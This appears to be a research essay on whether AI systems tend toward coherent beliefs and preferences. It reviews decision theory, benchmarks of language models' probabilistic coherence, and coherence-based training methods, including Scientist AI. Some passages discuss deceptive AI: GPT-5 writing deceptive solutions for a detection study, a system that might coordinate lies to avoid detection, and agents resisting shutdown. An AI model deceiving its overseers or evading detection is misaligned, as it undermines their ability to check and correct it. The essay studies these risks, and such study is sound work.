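Treating only after a negative test is dominated, because treating only after a positive test does better on average whether the patient is ill or healthy. Which of the other rules is best depends on the starting probability of illness. Always treating is best above about 31%, never treating is best below about 1.2%, and treating only after a positive test is best in between.

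Wald proved that this holds generally. If there are finitely many possible states of the world, observations and actions, and the agent can choose between rules at random, a rule is undominated exactly when it minimises the average cost for some starting probabilities that are all above zero. A graph with the costs in the two right-hand columns as its axes shows why. The rules and their mixtures fill a shape, and the undominated rules lie on its lower left edge. At every point on that edge, some straight line touches the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of the line gives the starting probabilities.

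An agent that follows an undominated rule therefore acts as if it had coherent beliefs, but those beliefs may be inaccurate. In a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, a doctor who always treats loses 0.95 per patient on average, compared with 0.195 for one who follows the test. Always treating is still undominated, because it would be the best rule if most patients were ill. The theorem also assumes that the cost of each result is already given as a single number, so it cannot show that an agent's goals will be coherent.

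Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that we can predict little about how a system will behave from this kind of coherence. According to the summary in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. For example, we can give a robot that only twitches a utility of 1 for each twitch it makes, at the moment it makes it, and 0 for anything else it might have done. The robot then maximises its utility perfectly. This is the emptiness problem again, with whole histories of behaviour in place of apples and bananas.

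A defender can answer that developers reward results rather than arbitrary histories, and a robot that twitches or runs in circles will get poor results. This is a good answer, but it rests on a fact about how people train AI rather than on the theorem. It also leaves room for systems that care about more than results. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* points out that an agent can have preferences over its own actions and still be competitive. For example, a trading program could pursue profit but refuse to act on inside information. How competitive it was would depend on how much profit it had to give up.

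The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection to the argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. The argument usually relies on theorems that supposedly prove an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences obey certain rules, but not that breaking the rules leads to a loss.

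One of those rules is completeness, which Sugden's Jane broke when she could not choose between a gamble and either £10 or £10.01. If she has £10.01, she might swap it for the gamble, then swap the gamble for £10, and end up a penny worse off. But Thornley points out that she can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the £10.01, she would refuse the £10 and keep the gamble. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, because she has none between the gamble and the £10.

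Defenders reply that Jane will then look as if her preferences were complete. Once she has exchanged £10.01 for the gamble, she acts as if it were worth at least that much to her, and the more choices she makes, the more such values she appears to have. This may be true of an agent with a long memory and a long history. But whether its preferences are actually complete could still matter for safety. Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, while still preferring to do well for however long they run. Under some further conditions, such an agent would not give up anything to avoid being switched off. This design would be impossible if the agent's preferences had to be complete.

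### Nearly optimal where tested

Even if incoherence is wasteful, fixing other flaws may help an AI more. The philosopher Adam Bales considers this in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025, according to PhilPeople). He accepts that developers and AI systems themselves will put enormous effort into making AI more capable, partly because of competition. But he doubts that this effort will remove every exploitable preference, since an AI may never meet a trader who would exploit them all. Coherence also doesn't protect an AI from someone who lies to it or knows more about the market.

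Bales notes that company boards survive fierce competition even though majority votes can be cyclic. If Alice ranks three plans in the order X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board will vote for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Removing such cycles also takes effort that could have gone into making the system better at something else, and the calculations may be too long to carry out in full.

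He concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI towards coherence, particularly in situations it often meets where exploitation is a real danger, though not necessarily very far. This seems right about traders but less convincing about waste, because the hospital loses lives whether or not anyone exploits its administrator. An agent that manages a budget or a long project could lose a great deal through inconsistent decisions that no opponent notices.

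Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a claim of about this strength. She describes three ways the pressure could work: an agent may reform itself, its makers may favour more coherent designs, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it. Self-reform is the least certain of these. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To become coherent, it has to give up one of these preferences. If it reverses its preference for C over A, it will later pay to exchange C for A, which by its present standards would leave it worse off. Makers and rivals don't face this difficulty, since they can judge the agent by results.

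One can calculate how much incoherence a good forecasting score allows. If a model's Brier scores on A and not-A, added together, average within 0.005 of the best possible, and its two probabilities always miss a total of 1 by the same amount, that amount can be at most 0.1. The probabilities could therefore add up to 1.1 every time. But the errors need not be constant, and a nearly optimal average can include a few gross contradictions. If a model gave 100% to both A and not-A on one pair of questions in every thousand, where the two were equally likely, and gave the best possible forecasts on the rest, its average would be only about 0.0005 worse than the best possible.

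Work on whether more capable models are more coherent also suffers from a confusion of terms. Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper defined incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which is closer to inconsistency across repeated runs than to violation of the probability axioms. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model with almost no error would still count as very incoherent by this measure if the remaining error were variance. A rock, which always does the same thing, would count as very coherent. The objection matters here because training reduces the total error, not the share due to variance. Suppose further training cuts a model's squared bias from 0.09 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.01 to 0.005. The model is now more accurate and less variable, but the share of its error due to variance has risen from 10% to 33%.

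### Coherence outside the training distribution

The argument depends most on the claim that agents stay coherent in situations unlike those in training, which neither Wald's theorem nor a good training score can establish. Suppose the doctor's test can also come back inconclusive, but never did during training. How the doctor would respond to an inconclusive result had no effect on the training score, so even a doctor with a perfect score could respond in any way, including differently for each patient.

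What happens then depends on how the agent got its score. Suppose two models give identical, coherent weather forecasts in training, and so get the same score. One calculates the chance of a dry day by subtracting the chance of rain from 1. The other has learned a separate rule for each wording of the question. If someone asks for the chance that a bridge will collapse and the chance that it will stand, the first model can use the same subtraction, while the second may give two numbers that don't add up to 1.

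Some evidence suggests that coherence in probabilities carries over to new tasks. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues, in a 2026 study, trained language models to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions, and that the improvement extended to tasks outside the training. Chandak and colleagues also found a drop in arbitrage that went beyond what they had trained for. But Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert made its budget choices much less consistent.

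Preferences are less likely than beliefs to stay coherent in this way. A forecast on an unfamiliar subject still has a right answer, so a model that is accurate about many subjects may get close to it and be nearly coherent as a result, but a choice between two goals may have no right answer. Suppose developers trained a programming agent on tasks where passing the tests and obeying the user never conflicted. If a user then asks it to leave a failing test alone, its training hasn't settled which goal comes first, so its choice may depend on how the user phrases the request.

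Defenders can reply that training continues after a model goes on sale. Developers train on its failures, and customers switch to a rival if it wastes their money, so the range of tested situations keeps growing. This should remove contradictions that are frequent and visibly expensive, as arbitrage removed preference reversals in the laboratory. It works much less well for a decision that an agent faces only once, or for a contradiction between two conversations that no one compares.

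## How coherent current language models are, and whether it tracks accuracy

Contradictions between a model's answers in separate conversations come to light only if someone compares them. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this for seven current models. The test was the law of total probability, which follows from the probability axioms. For an event X and a possible explanation Z,

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X|Z) + P(not-Z) × P(X|not-Z).

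One item concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. The prompt contains reports from three news sources along with their past records, and the model has to infer from these whether a source is careful or careless. The correct chance that one of them, the Gazette, is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, because the Gazette has reported that the plant will stay open. The overall chance of closure is therefore

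0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash put each question to the model in a separate conversation. Suppose a model answers the questions about the Gazette correctly, which implies a probability of 30.7% for the plant, but answers 35% when asked about the plant directly. Potash measured the gap, or "residual", in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are −0.62 for 35% and −0.81 for 30.7%, so the residual is about 0.20. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

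A gap may also be an accident of wording, so Potash asked some of the questions in three different ways. If the gaps on one item are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, they average zero, and averaging the answers across wordings would remove the incoherence. If they are +0.3, +0.4 and +0.2, the direct answer is too high to be consistent with the others with all three wordings. Because noise rarely averages exactly zero over three wordings, Potash subtracted a third of the variance of the gaps from their squared average. In the second case this gives 0.09 − 0.01/3 ≈ 0.087, and its square root, 0.29, is the persistent gap. Potash pooled this calculation over 83 comparisons for each model.

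| Model | Average gap | In percentage points | Wording noise | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
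| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but chance could explain the difference between GPT and Opus. Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, to a small degree, GPT showed persistent incoherence that chance is unlikely to explain. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items and reliably incoherent on a few. Those few count heavily because the persistent gap is based on squares, so it can exceed the average gap.

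All seven models were nearly coherent when the prompt stated every number and the item was a pure calculation. They did worst when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the event was a conjunction of several linked claims, with average gaps ranging from 0.16 for GPT to 0.80 for Haiku. Words alone were not the main problem, since six of the seven models had gaps of only 0.04 to 0.11 when diagnosing a faulty pump from a verbal description.

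Haiku tended to give the conjunctions a higher probability than its other answers implied, much as people do in the Linda problem, while Gemini tended to give them a lower one. Even within one model, the direction of the gap mostly varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove the gaps.

### Longer reasoning and better models

The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning before they answered. That comparison could mislead because the models come from different developers, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that led to more reasoning did not lead to more or less coherent answers. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and chance could explain each of them.

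Work on preferences suggests the opposite. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, but far fewer in models that used more reasoning tokens. The two results may be compatible. A model that reasons for 500 tokens may already have done all the arithmetic that Potash's questions need, and another thousand tokens will not help if it has misjudged what "usually" means.

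There is less evidence on whether models' mistakes become more or less systematic as they improve. Andrews cites 2023 work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which later models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones, but this concerns the amount of incoherence rather than its kind. Potash's figures show why amount and kind need separate measures. The persistent part makes up about 20% of GPT's mean squared gap and 23% of Haiku's, so by a measure based on shares, like the one in Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper, the two models are about equally systematic. But Haiku's persistent gap is more than four times as large. The size of the gap matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers, and GPT, the better model here, had a smaller gap in both the persistent part and the rest.

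### What an incoherent answer reveals

Potash built the items from known probabilities, and so could also check accuracy. In every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less.

Part of this is mathematically forced. The direct answer and the answer implied by the other questions cannot be far apart if both are close to the truth:

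gap ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the implied answer.

A gap of 0.6 means that at least one of the two estimates is off by 0.3 or more. The same minimum applies to any judge with that gap, including a model that answers at random.

If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the gap would have a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the error of the direct answer, even if coherence and knowledge had no further link. The correlations for GPT, Grok and GLM are clearly higher than this. The other four are also higher, but those differences could be due to chance. Item difficulty probably explains the excess, since a hard item should make a model both less accurate and less coherent.

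But real errors are not independent. A model that takes "usually" to mean 95% when the true figure is 75% may make the same mistake in every answer, which can leave the gap small. Even where the gap was 0.1 or less, the models' average error was 0.21 to 0.41, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. A small gap is therefore a weak reason to trust a model, though a large gap is a good reason to check it.

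The gap also does not show which answer is wrong. When Gemini was badly incoherent, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku.

One item shows how useful the check can be. It describes 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, some of which technicians had charged slowly and some fast. The question was how likely a battery picked at random would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, which is the share among batteries that the technicians had actually charged slowly. But they had used slow charging mostly on the older line, whose batteries did better with it. DeepSeek's own answers about each line were correct and implied

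0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605.

The direct answer confused what had happened to the slowly charged batteries with what slow charging would do to a typical battery. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. A reader could tell that something had gone wrong without knowing the right answer.

These tests cover what a model states, which may differ from what guides its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether models act on the probabilities they state. If they do, then once researchers know a model's stated probability, no other detail of the case should help them predict its decision. For every model and every dataset tested, other details did help.

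The researchers also tested the law of iterated expectation, under which today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after learning more. Someone who puts the chance of a disease at 30% satisfies this law if they expect a test to have a 40% chance of raising their estimate to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%, because 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. The language models usually broke the law by much more than random forests trained on the same kind of data. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one. A developer could therefore make a model's stated probabilities coherent without changing how it acts.

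### Earlier checks on probabilities

Potash's test belongs to a line of work that began with simpler questions. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues (2025) checked whether AI forecasters were coherent on negations, conjunctions and conditional probabilities. They scored each violation by how much an adversary could improve the forecasts whatever the outcome, which is a practical use of the accuracy-dominance theorem.

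In tests of language model forecasters, even models that reasoned at length showed substantial consistency violations. More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. An organisation could therefore use consistency to compare forecasters before any of the events took place, though this only ranks them on average.

In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested several families of language models on identities from probability theory and found systematic incoherence that resembled people's. Their questions were about events stated in the prompt, while Potash's models had to infer something hidden. Their test also did not separate persistent incoherence from noise caused by wording, so some of the incoherence they measured may have come from answers that changed with the wording. By October 2026 the simplest coherence checks had become easy for models. In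 Potash's data, the probabilities each model gave to a full set of alternatives typically summed to within 0.02 of 1.

The idea of using coherence checks where nobody knows the right answer goes back to at least 2023, when Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed it for models that outperform people. If a superhuman forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, an examiner may not be able to tell whether that is correct, but can still object if it also gives a 50% chance that the event won't happen.

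### Whether models have coherent preferences

In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to language models' choices. According to Andrews's summary, larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility, but some had goals that people would find unappealing. If this is right, larger models are more coherent but not necessarily better behaved.

A utility function that fits a model's choices well can be weaker evidence of coherence than it seems. To fit one, researchers collect many choices between pairs of outcomes and find the numbers that best predict them. These numbers, like a reward model's scores, always rank the outcomes transitively, even when the choices are intransitive. The relevant measure of coherence is how many choices the numbers fail to predict.

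Measured coherence also depends on how researchers ask the questions. If a model always picks the first option, and researchers ask about each pair in both orders and average the results, it picks each option half the time. The fitted utilities are then all equal, so the model looks perfectly coherent and indifferent between all the outcomes, though it has no preferences about them. Forcing a choice also hides the incomplete preferences that Sugden and Thornley describe, because a model with no preference between two outcomes still has to name one.

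Andrews proposes tests based on representation theorems, which give the exact conditions under which some coherent set of beliefs or goals could explain a person's or system's answers. The tests do not depend on how well a particular utility function fits. A model passes if some coherent explanation of its answers exists and fails if none does. If it passes, no further test of the same answers could rule out a coherent explanation.

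The most demanding of these tests, based on a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model can buy tickets that each pay $1 if it rains or $1 if it stays dry:

| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50 cents | 50 cents | 120 | 80 |
| $300 | 40 cents | 60 cents | 270 | 320 |

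These choices are consistent if we treat them simply as purchases of two goods, because the model couldn't afford the second basket in the first problem and so never turned it down. But the theorem also assumes that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. Under that assumption, a buyer who chooses more rain tickets when both kinds cost the same must think rain is at least 50% likely. A buyer who chooses more dry tickets when they cost 50% more than rain tickets must think dry weather is at least 60% likely. Those probabilities add up to more than 100%, so no single belief about the weather fits both choices.

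Andrews offers these as tools but does not use them to measure any models. He cites a 2023 study in which Chen and others asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 in each, compared with 0.881 for the Dutch adults whom Choi and colleagues tested. The two figures come from different experiments, and GPT-3.5 had few opportunities to contradict itself because it chose between only two goods and faced relatively few budgets. Harder tests reveal more contradictions. Andrews also cites Chadwick and colleagues, who in 2025 exploited language models directly with Dutch books and money pumps.

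### Training for coherence

A developer can penalise incoherence without knowing the right answers, so coherence is an attractive training target for tasks that people cannot check. Andrews mentions several attempts. Betz and Richardson (2023) made models more probabilistically coherent by training them on their own output, and Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced how much a model's predictions drift as it samples more of its own text.

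Coherent answers can be false. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to answer 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions without affirming both a claim and its negation. Only one of them is right on every question, and consistency alone is not enough to identify it.

An early method, contrast-consistent search, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), looks for the answer inside the model. Researchers write each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record the numbers that the model computes as it processes each version. They then search for a way of combining those numbers into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, with a low value of

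[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]².

A second penalty discourages hedging, since assigning 50% probability to both versions would otherwise score perfectly. The hope was that few things in a model besides truth would be so consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this structure is not unique to knowledge. Suppose a rule counts "yes" as true whenever the question mentions a banana, and "no" as true otherwise. It always gives one answer a probability of 1 and the other 0, so both penalties are as low as possible. In experiments, methods of this kind picked up whatever feature was most prominent in the model's internal numbers, which was not always knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to face the same problem, for example in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character in its prompt believes.

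### Letting the answers predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization adds another test. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask a pretrained model to label a large set of claims as true or false, and score the labels by

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others, and α is the weight on this sum. Coherence here mostly means that the labels follow a pattern the model can use to predict them, which is different from obeying the probability axioms.

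An example with four claims shows what this adds to logical consistency. The first claim is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. Logic requires the claims in each pair to get opposite labels, which allows four combinations. Two of these follow a single pattern, favouring either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. Logic doesn't decide between those two, but favouring honesty and correct code fits better with what a pretrained model has learned from human writing, so those labels score higher.

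The algorithm starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that best fits the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the score, and sometimes keeps ones that don't, to avoid getting stuck. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the algorithm could correct them later.

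Models trained on the resulting labels did almost as well as models trained on the correct ones. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at checking mathematical solutions, and 90.9% against 92.0% on a test of common misconceptions. At judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on people's labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another model did the scoring, so the result depends partly on that model's judgment.

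The method fails when the model does not already have the concept. Wen and colleagues built a set of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method also almost always gave every comparison of two responses the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

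A harder case arises when the model has the right concept but another is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using several related methods, including a stand-in for Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute. When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

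Labels that sort statements into left and right can be very coherent, because each one helps to predict the others. Canavan and colleagues warn that people may not notice when a method finds the wrong pattern, because they would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to compare with. The experiments used fairly small models from 2024. Truth might be more prominent in a better model, but the model might equally get better at recognising what its users believe.

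### A theory of self-improvement

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set. They describe debate between two copies of a model as one way to search for a highly coherent set. Internal Coherence Maximization has a closely related objective.

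In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one. The other 70% split equally between mustard and something else on burgers, and independently between ketchup and something else on fries, so each of those four combinations has a probability of 17.5%. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, although mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%.

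In this example, the most coherent pair of answers gets fewer individual answers right on average, a drawback that Qiu and colleagues do not discuss at length. Someone guessing a stranger's sauces for two foods is most likely to get both right by answering mayonnaise twice, which has a 30% chance of being fully correct, against 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. But mayonnaise twice yields an average of 0.6 correct answers, compared with 0.7 for mustard and ketchup.

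Qiu and colleagues prove a narrower result than their title suggests. One way for a developer with some correct answers to avoid overfitting them is to penalise sets of answers to which a chosen model assigns low probability. Qiu and colleagues prove that the model closest to the process that generated the data gives the highest guaranteed accuracy in the worst cases, which makes a pretrained model the natural choice. They acknowledge that a better guarantee need not mean better results in practice. It is only a conjecture that coherence alone can work, with no correct answers in the objective.

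In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a small language model repeatedly reconsidered its answers to 100 school maths problems in light of its answers to the others. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds in the best of four settings. On problems it had not used in this way, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but nobody could identify that round without the correct answers. Some early runs collapsed into a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, and the researchers had to keep mixing in the original model's answers to prevent this.

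They also used a very small model to judge honest and deliberately deceptive solutions written by GPT-5. It rated the deceptive solutions as more plausible individually, but they increased one another's plausibility less than the honest solutions did. This suggests that a lie is harder to fit with related work than a correct solution. However, GPT-5 wrote these lies on request, and a system trained to avoid detection might coordinate its lies better.

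Qiu and colleagues address the worry that a conspiracy theory can be coherent but false. They reply that a pretrained model has learned from too much accurate text to assign most coherent falsehoods a high probability. This is a fair answer for falsehoods that the training text contradicts, but it offers little protection against one that most of the text repeats. They also leave open whether their method always leads to a single best set of beliefs.

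### Scientist AI

The most ambitious plan to train for coherence comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as a system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the design Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, gives the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from applying Bayes' rule to a starting set of beliefs and all the data. Training pushes it towards this target by removing inconsistencies, and never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it.

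Predicting text reproduces human mistakes. To address this, the design first rewrites most sources as records of who claimed what, where and when. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would enter the data as the fact that a certain author wrote it on a certain date. The Predictor then has to explain why people wrote what they did, and the best explanation of a claim may be that the author was mistaken.

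Bengio and colleagues expect that the Predictor's quick answers may be incoherent. A second component, the Explainer, therefore proposes hidden facts that might bear on the question, and the system averages over them by the law of total probability. Averaging helps only if the probabilities that go into it are good. Potash designed the test of the seven models with this system in mind. In those models, which had not been trained for it, the averaged answer was closer to the truth than the direct one on only 39% to 49% of items.

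So far, Scientist AI is a design with a mathematical safety argument. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause harm on purpose, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which training would not reward. The guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, which they acknowledge can be wrong if there is too little data or the starting beliefs are bad.

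A Predictor can also be wrong about how its evidence is connected. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1%, and a news report of it is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ and raise the probability to 91%. If nine of them copied the first, the odds only double and the probability should be about 2%. A Predictor that mistook the copies for independent reports would assign 91% and still be perfectly coherent, so further training for consistency would not correct it. Recording the source and date of each claim should help it notice the copying, but Bengio and colleagues have only listed requirements for that step and have not yet given an algorithm.
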